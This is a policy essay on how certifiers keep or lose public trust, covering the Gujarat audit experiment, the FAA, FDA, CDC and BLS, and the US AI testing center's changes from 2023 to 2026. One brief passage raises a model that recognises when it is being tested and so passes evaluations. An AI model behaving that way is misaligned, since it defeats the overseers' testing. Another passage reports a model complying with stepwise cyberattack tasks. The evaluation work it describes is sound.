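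There is some separate evidence for the bonus. Reported pollution under the new system fell through the first year as factories cleaned up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began in the second year. This part of the study wasn't randomised, so another change at the same time could explain the jump. There are also tentative signs that re-checks alone improve accuracy. Auditors who had recently been re-checked at a factory under the old rules reported more accurately at factories under those rules.

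The Gujarat re-checks also created a risk that a false certificate would be discovered. Strausz's theory of honest certification assumes that discovery is certain, but neighbours of a polluting factory may never find out what its chimney emits.

The experiment lasted two years, and the researchers warn that the engineering colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors they checked. About three in ten factories in each group submitted no audit, so the improvement in reporting applies only to those that did. The researchers estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory at a cost of $1,300, but they call these figures far from definitive because the calculation relies on several strong assumptions.

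Several features of the Gujarat experiment would be hard to reproduce for frontier models, including the number of readings each auditor reports. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has a 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that at least one is re-checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An AI auditor might issue only three reports a year, and if all three were false, the chance would be 49%. With so few models, though, a regulator could re-check every audit at low cost.

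Measurement is a bigger obstacle. Two laboratories can sample the same chimney with the same equipment, and Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant. Two AI testers would need the same version of the model, the same tools and an agreed way to score the answers. Even then, re-checks can catch an auditor who lies or cuts corners, but not an error that both testers share, such as passing a model that recognises when it is being tested. Random assignment also has a drawback, because new auditors need time to learn a developer's systems. The researchers suggest that in complex fields such as financial auditing, each assignment should last longer than a year.

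### Looking trustworthy and being trustworthy

The survey experiments measure how trustworthy a body looks, while the Gujarat experiment measures whether auditors deserved trust. Nobody asked the people of Gujarat what they thought of the auditors or checked whether *Nature* published worse science after its endorsement. A government can adopt a design with more confidence when both kinds of evidence support it.

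Both studies support keeping a checker independent of anyone with a stake in the result. Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted the journal less and requested its article less often, and auditors who no longer depended on a factory for their next contract filed far fewer false reports. Zhang tested closeness to politicians and Duflo and colleagues tested dependence on firms, and an AI certifier needs protection from both. AI developers that hire their own auditors would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

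The evidence also supports reporting bad news. Health authorities gained trust by disclosing a vaccine's drawbacks, and the clearest sign of honest auditing in Gujarat was that auditors suddenly began reporting pollution readings above the limit. If a certifier never reports a failure, its supporters should therefore be as worried as its critics.

The two kinds of evidence differ on whether the checker should be public or private. Respondents in the Gothenburg and Stockholm experiment slightly preferred government to companies, but the Gujarat auditors were private firms before and after the reform. The reform changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. A private auditor under those rules could be more reliable than a government laboratory whose director fears the minister, even if the public prefers the laboratory.

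They also differ on openness. Audit reports in Gujarat became more accurate even though they went only to the factory and the regulator. Publishing more would not have made the old reports true. The old system had certified auditors, a court order behind it and harsh penalties on paper. These would probably have reassured survey respondents, but the system still produced false reports on a large scale. A body can copy the features that impress survey respondents, such as a candid tone or a stated commitment to safety, much more easily than it can submit to unannounced re-checks.

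A certifier could show its honesty by publishing the re-check results, including how often its auditors were wrong and by how much. The vaccine experiments suggest that admitting such errors would harm its reputation less than vague reassurance would, though it would probably also make people less willing to use the models the certifier had passed.

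## Public agencies that lost trust in aviation, health and statistics

Four American agencies whose technical work most people accept without checking have lost the confidence of people who used to rely on them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost it after leaving too much of its checking to a manufacturer, which is a form of capture. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the official employment and inflation figures, lost it when politicians pressured them, replaced their leaders or changed their advice.

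### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

Certifying an airliner is probably the closest existing equivalent to certifying a frontier model. The FAA must approve an American design before it can carry passengers, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do checks on its behalf. Until 2019, regulators in other countries mostly accepted the FAA's decisions on American aircraft without repeating the work.

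The 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). One faulty sensor could trigger new software that pushed the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

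After an 18-month investigation of the 737 MAX crashes, the House Transportation Committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA. It found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing" (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes*, 2020). It also criticised the arrangement under which Boeing employees did the FAA's certification work. Those employees depended on the manufacturer for their salaries, much as the auditors in Gujarat depended on the factory for their next contract.

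Foreign regulators were the first to lose trust in the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) over the Boeing 737 MAX. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did so a day later. The FAA was still saying it saw no basis for a grounding, but it grounded the aircraft the day after EASA. EASA then announced that it would approve Boeing's design changes itself, without delegating any of that work to the FAA. It reviewed the design more broadly, flew its own tests and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023, though the trade dispute with the United States may partly explain the delay.

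The public's reaction is harder to measure. Gallup's *Job Ratings of Many Key Federal Agencies Decline* (2021) covered 15 agencies, but not the FAA. By September 2025, fewer than 35% of Americans thought the FAA was doing an excellent or good job, according to Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025). A collision near Washington had killed 67 people that January, so the rating is weak evidence of how the public reacted to the MAX. A year later the FAA's rating was 43%, behind only the Postal Service and NASA among the agencies Gallup asked about.

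The Democratic majority's staff wrote the investigation's report, and committee Republicans did not endorse it. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, the FAA replied that it was already improving its "organization, processes, and culture" and that Boeing would have to change the design before the aircraft flew again. There is also a serious argument for delegation, since the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. Frontier AI developers would make the same argument to anyone certifying their models.

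The FAA regained only some of the trust it had lost. Congress tightened the agency's control over delegated staff in December 2020. Foreign regulators still accept much of the FAA's work, but EASA said it would examine American designs more closely. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing's production. A captured regulator would have been unlikely to do that, so the limit is better evidence of change than the agency's promises in 2020.

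### The FDA in autumn 2020

In March 2020 the FDA authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted against COVID-19. It withdrew the authorisation in June because the drug was unlikely to work. In August, Trump accused the "deep state" at the FDA of delaying vaccine trials until after the November election. The next day the agency authorised a treatment made from the blood plasma of recovered patients. The FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, overstated its benefit at a press conference and then apologised.

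KFF (2020), a health research organisation, found in September that 62% of Americans worried political pressure would lead the FDA to approve a vaccine without making sure it was safe. The figure was 85% among Democrats, 61% among independents and 35% among Republicans. KFF Health News' *Most Adults Wary of Taking Any Vaccine Approved Before the Election* reported that only 42% of adults would have taken a vaccine approved before the election. KFF's figures have no earlier baseline, so they can't show how much of the worry was new.

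The governors of New York and California, both Democrats, responded much as EASA had, setting up their own panels of scientists to review the FDA's decision. In a reversal of the usual roles, nine vaccine developers tried to reassure the public about the regulator by promising not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their products were safe and effective.

Despite White House resistance, the FDA published a standard in October that called for about two months of safety data after most participants' last dose. That ruled out approval before the election, and Trump called it a "political hit job". The FDA authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, a day after its outside advisers debated the data and voted in public. The state panels endorsed the decision within days.

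There is some evidence that trust recovered, but it is not conclusive. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who would definitely or probably get vaccinated rose from 51% in September 2020 to 60% in November. The first trial results arrived in that period, so the rise can't all be attributed to the FDA's new standard. In Gallup's polls, the share of all adults who rated the FDA's work as excellent or good fell from 44% in 2019 to 40% in 2021, a smaller drop than most agencies had. Among Democrats it rose from 37% to 62%. The FDA had defied a president they opposed, but his departure from office may also explain the rise.

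### The CDC from the pandemic to 2026

The CDC lost Republicans' trust during the pandemic and Democrats' trust after 2025. Before the pandemic, majorities of both parties thought it did a good job. By 2021, after it had repeatedly changed its advice on matters such as masks, the share of Republicans who thought so had fallen from 70% to 16% (Adkins, 2026, *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*).

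The second fall in trust followed changes in leadership. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025 and in June dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. In August the White House fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, who later testified that she had refused to approve vaccine recommendations in advance. Kennedy disputed her account. The agency rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism in November, and later cut the number of diseases covered by its routine childhood vaccination schedule from 17 to 11.

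| Question | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC does an excellent or good job, 2019 to 2021 (Gallup) | 64% to 40% | 61% to 72% | 71% to 14% |
| CDC does an excellent or good job, 2024 to 2026 (Gallup) | 40% to 26% | 65% to 20% | 19% to 32% |
| Trust CDC health recommendations, 2025 to 2026 (Harvard) | 77% to 50% | 92% to 34% | 63% to 67% |
| Trust federal economic data, 2025 to 2026 (YouGov) | 53% to 40% | 54% to 22% | 55% to 67% |

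The first row leaves out independents who lean towards a party, and the second and third rows count them as party supporters. The Harvard figures come from a poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2026) and the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity.

Between 2024 and 2026, Democrats' rating of the CDC fell about three and a half points for each point that Republicans' rating rose. On Harvard's question the ratio was more than 14 to 1. Trust among independents also fell, from 77% to 47%. A government that takes control of a technical body to please its own supporters can therefore lose far more trust than it gains.

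Polls disagree about which party now trusts the CDC more. In February 2026, 51% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans called the agency trustworthy in YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026). A month later, a Harvard poll found that trust in the CDC's health recommendations was 33 points higher among Republicans. Democrats may still have trusted the agency's scientists while rejecting advice written by its new leaders. Americans seem to distinguish between political leaders and government staff. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), about half said the president's political beliefs strongly influence the information the federal government provides, and only a quarter said this of federal employees' beliefs.

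### Where people turned instead

*Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that Americans' confidence in their own provider held up while their confidence in the CDC, the FDA and the National Institutes of Health fell in 2025. KFF found that doctors and other providers were the most trusted source of health information among supporters of both parties.

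Other organisations and states also began to do the CDC's job of recommending vaccines. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional association of children's doctors, published a vaccine schedule that differed from the government's. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations. Parents now have to choose between schedules, and a doctor in one state may follow different advice from a doctor in another.

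Trust in these alternatives to the CDC also fell. In the year to spring 2026, it dropped from 80% to 66% for state health departments and from 82% to 70% for local ones, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Both now have a clear lead over the CDC only because they lost less trust than it did. If a government took control of its AI testing institute, private evaluators might likewise become the most trusted testers and still be less trusted than before.

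### The Bureau of Labor Statistics after August 2025

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that the United States had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for earlier months by a total of more than 250,000. The same day, Trump called the figures "rigged" and fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, who was in the second year of a four-year term. The commissioner has no part in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before their release, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025).

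Axios' *Trump firing of BLS head imperils trust in economic data* (2025) reports that JPMorgan's chief US economist, Michael Feroli, warned that the dismissal posed risks to monetary policy and financial stability. A central bank that doubts the employment figures may set interest rates wrongly. But there was little sign that anyone had altered the data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that the revisions were unusually large but that rigging the numbers would be difficult. Three months after the dismissal, Reason's *You Can Still Trust the BLS—for Now* (2025) defended the figures but warned that their reliability would depend on what the administration did next.

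Public trust in federal economic data split along party lines. In March 2025, when Trump was already president, 54% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans trusted the data, according to YouGov's *Trust in Government Statistics* (2025). When YouGov asked again about a year later, 22% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans did.

People's opinion of the statisticians changed much less. In YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2025), 33% called the BLS trustworthy a few months before the dismissal and 30% did six months after it, a difference that could be due to chance. The polling firm SSRS (2026) found that 42% thought federal statistics were generally accurate and 35% thought the people who compile them were honest and professional, neither significantly different from 2025. But the share with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the statistics fell from 27% to 20%.

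One explanation is that people take "data reported by the federal government" to mean what the president says about the economy, but think of career staff when asked about statistical agencies. Another is that few people know enough about the BLS to change their minds about it, since half of YouGov's respondents either chose the neutral answer or said they didn't know. Both explanations matter for a testing institute with a capable but little-known staff, because its good reputation among experts would not stop the public from doubting a result that a minister announced.

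Since the dismissal, a strong jobs report is less convincing, but a weak one is at least as believable as before, for the same reason that a failing result from a friendly certifier deserves full weight. The first sign of trouble for users of the data would be a pattern of strong reports that private payroll figures did not confirm.

### How capture differs from politicization in practice

The company that the FAA was supposed to check influenced the agency's routine decisions, and outsiders learned the extent of this influence only after two crashes and an 18-month inquiry. Political interference at the CDC and the BLS was mostly visible from the start, because dismissals and new recommendations are widely reported. A captured agency can therefore keep a reputation it doesn't deserve for years, and an agency under political attack can lose its reputation before its work gets worse.

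Capture and politicization also reduce trust among different groups. Other regulators lost trust in the FAA because of capture, and they had the skill to repeat its work and their own passengers to protect. Politicization divided the public by party, and at the CDC it also reduced trust among many doctors and state officials.

Capture and politicization also need different remedies. To avoid capture, a certifier needs enough expertise of its own, control over anyone to whom it delegates checks, and rules that make managers explain in writing why they overruled a specialist. To avoid politicization, it needs a head whom ministers can't easily dismiss, fixed publication dates, and results that ministers see only shortly before release. The BLS commissioner was dismissed despite her four-year term, but the agency already had the other two protections, which helps explain why economists kept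 using its figures.

If ministers have no power over a regulator, it may grow closer to the industry it deals with every day, but giving them the power to prevent that can make it less independent of them. This trade-off gives politicians their strongest argument for intervening.

### The case that the agencies were already political

Kennedy justified his changes at the CDC as a way to restore trust. When he dismissed the vaccine advisers, he accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest and of approving whatever vaccines came before it. He also predicted that the shorter childhood schedule would "rebuild trust in public health" (KFF, 2026).

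Part of his argument is sound. Republicans' trust in the CDC had collapsed long before he took office. KFF found that even in September 2020, during Trump's first term, 42% of Americans thought the agency paid too much attention to politics. An agency that half the country distrusts can't do its job well, and its leaders can reasonably try something new.

The early results do not support the prediction. Among people who had heard about the new schedule, 53% told KFF that it made them trust federal health agencies less, and 14% said it made them trust the agencies more. Supporters of Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" movement split almost evenly, 28% to 27%. The share of Republicans who trusted the CDC's and the FDA's vaccine information was about 10 percentage points higher in April 2025 than in 2023, according to KFF, but by January 2026 their trust in the CDC on vaccines was back to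 about its 2023 level (KFF, 2026).

Trump defended dismissing the BLS commissioner with claims of both fraud and poor performance. The Washington Times (2025) reports that he gave the bureau's record under President Biden as the main reason, particularly an overestimate of 818,000 jobs that it corrected in August 2024. Errors of that size are a fair reason to ask for better methods, but this one is weak evidence of a plot to help Democrats, because the BLS published the correction less than three months before a presidential election that the Democrats lost.

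Trump was right that the FDA's two-month standard delayed any approval until after the election. But the agency had published a scientific reason that outsiders could examine, and it applied the standard to every developer. Kennedy took the opposite approach with his changes. In the Harvard poll, 60% of Americans agreed that federal health agencies had made too many decisions in the past year without following standard processes.

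### What before-and-after polls cannot show

None of these polls had a comparison group, meaning a similar population that did not experience the change, and other things happened at the same time. Trust in the CDC first fell during a pandemic and a change of president. Between YouGov's two surveys of economic data, the government also raised tariffs and shut down for six weeks, and the shutdown kept the BLS from collecting the data for an October 2025 unemployment rate. Pollsters interviewed different people each time, so some of the change within a party may come from people joining or leaving it.

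Trust in agencies also shifts with the party in power, as Gallup found after each recent change of party in the White House. Ratings of other agencies can serve as a rough comparison. Between 2019 and 2021, Republicans' ratings of 13 agencies fell by an average of 25 points, or about 22 without the CDC. Their rating of the CDC fell by 57. If it would otherwise have moved like the rest, about 35 points of that fall were specific to the CDC. By the same method, about 18 points of the FDA's 25-point gain among Democrats were specific to the FDA.

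A second check is to compare two years under the same president. In 2020, 48% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats had at least a moderate amount of trust in federal agencies' information about the government, according to AP-NORC. In 2026, the figures were 49% for Republicans and 41% for Democrats. So Trump's presidency alone does not explain the Democrats' distrust in 2026. Their trust could have fallen because of the dismissals, the new health policies or anything else they disliked about his second term. No poll can separate these causes, and the effect of one decision, such as McEntarfer's dismissal, is even harder to isolate.

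### Whether trust comes back

The CDC's rating fell to 50% in 2014, when Ebola reached the United States, but recovered to 66% by 2017. It dropped to 40% in 2021 and stayed at 40% or 41% for three years, even after the COVID-19 emergency ended. Over the same period, Republicans' rating of the agency rose only from 16% to 19%.

People may forgive an agency for a frightening episode once the danger passes, but party loyalty gives them a continuing reason to distrust it. Ebola and the pandemic, two episodes at one agency, can't prove this, and the pandemic was a much larger shock. Still, Republicans' rating of the agency remains low even with their own party in charge. Adkins reports that it was 32% in September 2026, less than half its 2019 level. The agency will lose support overall with each change of president if one party's rating falls by more than the other's rises.

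Brian Castrucci, who heads the de Beaumont Foundation, told PBS that Republican support could drop again under the next Democratic president. Nobody knows yet whether Democrats' trust would return at the same time, because the next presidential election is in 2028.

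## The US government's AI testing center, 2023 to 2026

The US government's AI testing center had less than three years of accepted work behind it when people began to doubt it, while the FAA, the FDA, the CDC and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had decades. Most of the companies that build the leading models are American, so the center is the public tester closest to them and an obvious place for Washington to put a certifier. It has had three names since 2023, and three people led it in turn between April and July 2026.

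### The AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that develops measurement methods and guidelines but does not regulate companies. The institute could not require developers to hand over models, so it relied on voluntary agreements and signed the first ones with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024.

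In April 2024 the American and British governments agreed to develop a common approach to safety testing, exchange staff and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. and U.K. to Collaborate on AI Safety Testing Frameworks* (2024). By the end of the year the two governments' institutes were testing models before release and had published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Because both governments put their names to these findings about American products, neither could easily have altered a result alone.

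The institute also worked with security agencies from early on. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group called TRAINS, which brought in experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The group continued after the change of president and was still expanding in May 2026.

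### A new mission in 2025

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

Much of the technical work stayed the same. The center would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. But Lutnick also told it to assess how the United States was doing in international AI competition, and to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. Abroad, it was to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and help secure American dominance of AI standards.

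A body with these duties has a reason to judge American models more leniently than Chinese ones. The FAA once had a similar conflict, because its legal mission was to promote air travel as well as regulate it until Congress removed the promotional duty in 1996. Lutnick's center went further by becoming industry's main contact in the government.

The center's work changed less than its mission. It kept testing models, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes. The statement also gave it the lead only on unclassified evaluations, a limit that mattered a year later.

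### Four days in April, and five agreements

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as the center's director on Monday 20 April 2026 and was out by Thursday. According to a Washington Post report summarized on Slashdot (2026), unnamed people said that the White House had forced him out and that his work for Anthropic had worried officials. One of them said some senior White House figures had not heard about the appointment in advance. The Commerce Department gave Mitchell a milder account, saying it had chosen someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities.

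Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". The NSA was nevertheless using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company had given it to only about 40 organisations.

A quarrel with one company explains Burns's removal better than a general rule against hiring from developers does. Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, kept his post as the center's head of AI safety. Burns would have been judging the products of a company he had just left, which is a reasonable objection and the kind of conflict that critics of regulatory capture usually worry about. But the usual remedy is to keep the official out of decisions about a former employer.

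The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. On 5 May he announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* presents them as expanded collaborations with leading American laboratories. The center had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's instructions and the president's AI plan, so five American developers had now promised access.

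The new agreements cover tests before and after a model's release. Developers may also supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions help testers measure what a model can do, because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one.

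Later that month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three agreements without explaining why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer is an AI policy news site whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety research. NIST's list of announcements is consistent with the report. It has no entry for the agreements, and nothing between an evaluation published on 1 May and one published in July.

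### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the secret benchmark for models' hacking abilities. It put three officials in charge: the Treasury secretary, the director of the NSA and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks and infrastructure. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides when the government may share its assessments with developers and researchers. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model before its wider release, and the final version cut this to 30.

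The center was not among the three agencies. Its 2025 mission covered only unclassified evaluations, so this could be a sensible division of labour, with the NSA handling classified evaluations and the center handling the rest. But some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

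The chosen agencies differed in capacity. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute often critical of the administration, points out that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA has far more technical expertise, but its experts work in secret.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, a White House adviser to the president. The center could continue its tests and share the results inside the government. The Journal linked the instruction to concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

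Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He supported the NSA's role in testing but asked the White House to let the center keep working alongside the security agencies and, "to the extent possible", publish (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He called NIST's experts a trusted resource for the country's top AI companies.

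Budd belongs to the president's party and endorsed the purpose of the order, so his complaint is harder to dismiss as partisan than one from a Democrat. However, his case for openness rested largely on competition with China, and he did not ask specifically for reports on the weaknesses of American models, which the public would need to judge a certificate.

### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

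In the same week as the Journal's report, Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with extra guardrails. On 12 June the US government banned global access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026). The government imposed the ban through export controls, which let the Commerce Department restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners.

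A government might want a technical testing body for a decision like this. The center belongs to the department that issued the ban, and it seems to have tested the model days before the ban. Fall also reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. Yet Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome. It describes a contest among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

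Politico's list of officials in the first discussions, reproduced by Transformer, includes nobody from the center. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while another White House economic official argued for terms closer to what Sacks wanted. Within days the dispute also deepened a rivalry over AI policy between Bessent and Cairncross. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's side thought Cairncross had been too slow, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

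The center's problem in this case was that officials could decide without it. Nobody has accused it of producing a biased result. If officials can decide without a certifier, its certificate would not bind the company or the government that owns the certifier.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. Quartz (2026) reports that the department gave no reason. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary, though in April it had announced him simply as the next director. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but the post was still empty on 8 November.

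### What the center published after June

On that date the Associated Press reported that the center "has stopped publishing its research" (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The center's website contradicts the claim as worded. The table gives the assessments of named models that the website lists, including the two early ones that the center published with the British.

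| Published | Model | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, with UK AISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States |
| December 2024, with UK AISI | o1 | United States |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | China |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China |
| After mid-August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China |

On 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's report, the center released its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (NIST, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The list also includes joint work with UK AISI, guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much a model improves people's performance. The draft is open for comment until February 2027.

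The Associated Press may have meant something narrower, since it also reports that members of Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of certain systems had stopped. The pause may have covered only American models, or officials may have lifted it or made exceptions for Chinese ones. The first two stand-alone assessments after Budd's letter were the kind he had praised, but there is no evidence that the letter caused them.

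The center's focus on Chinese models predates the pause. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* dates from 2025, before anyone had reported a restriction on publishing. Every stand-alone assessment on the list since the June 2025 renaming has covered a Chinese model. The pause may therefore have blocked reports the center was planning, but it did not end a series of public assessments of American models.

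A reader who suspects the center of favouring American firms should discount its criticisms of Chinese models, since even a slight suspicion that it fails models on purpose makes a fail much weaker evidence. They can fully accept its favourable findings about Chinese models, because a body that wanted those models to look bad would not invent praise for them. Silence about an American model isn't evidence either way if the pause covers all such models, but it is a mild bad sign if officials decide case by case, because they would have a reason to release good results.

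### How fair the GLM-5.2 report looks

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows few signs of a rigged test. It compares the model with three American ones and concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at its release. The table gives selected scores as percentages.

| Test | Open to outsiders? | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
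|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on a browser component | Yes | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | Yes | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing software | Yes | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | No | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

The testers took steps that helped the Chinese model. They used Z.ai's recommended settings and, on mathematics tests, its custom prompt, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower. They also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that they had set the model up correctly.

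Their safety findings were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, and none of the publicly known attacks hijacked it when it worked as an agent with email and documents. But it never refused the tasks that involved building a working cyberattack step by step, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

Outsiders can check much of this, because the Chinese model is free to download and three of the four tests in the table are public. They can't check PortBench, which the center relied on when it disputed Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 was roughly as good at coding as recent Claude models. The public SWE-Bench scores also support the center's conclusion. The center has a good reason to keep PortBench private, since developers could otherwise train on the answers, but readers have to trust the center more when they can't check the test.

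The center has published some findings about American models. It measured the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the companies' outer layer of safeguards switched off. But it published these scores only for comparison with a Chinese model, and the tests of safeguards did not include Mythos Preview. The list shows no stand-alone assessment of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the two models that the government had considered dangerous enough to ban.

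### A third name and a new chain of command

At the end of September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is its old AI topic page under a new title. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, but the administration uses the term for all AI. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the new body Trump set up to coordinate policy.

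On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier.

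If that is right, the White House helped run the center from about April, the month Burns was removed and two months before the pause on reports. The October plan would then have formalised an existing arrangement. It would also put three senior testers under the man who reportedly helped order the pause.

The Associated Press added in November that the center's officials had "recently" been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who asked not to be named. The White House did not answer its specific questions. Anonymous accounts deserve some caution, but these came from people with different interests, and The Information's sources included serving officials who defended the change.

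### Two readings of White House control

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings for political reasons or to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope is for such institutions to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who serve the public. The record supports the concern about control of staff and publications, but there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding.

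Supporters of the arrangement argue that it could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The export-control dispute supports their case, because the center had capable staff and a relevant test but almost no influence. Britain's example also offers some support, since UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. But these benefits had not appeared by November, when the center still had no permanent head and its regular budget had not grown.

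The center could influence policy without officials controlling its results. Its director could attend White House meetings while its scientists published on fixed dates, with officials seeing the findings only shortly beforehand. The Bureau of Labor Statistics worked under similar rules, but none of the reports on the center mentions such a protection.

Secrecy is easier to justify for some findings than for others. A detailed description of how a model attacks a browser could help criminals, and developers need time to fix a weakness before others learn about it. Yet the center publicly reported that GLM-5.2 will help build cyberattacks without refusing, although anyone can download that model and no company can fix the copies. Officials could reply that users of a model already in circulation need a warning, while the maker of an unreleased model can fix it quietly. That justifies delaying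 the publication of results on American models, but not withholding even a summary once the model is on sale.

### Money and legal status

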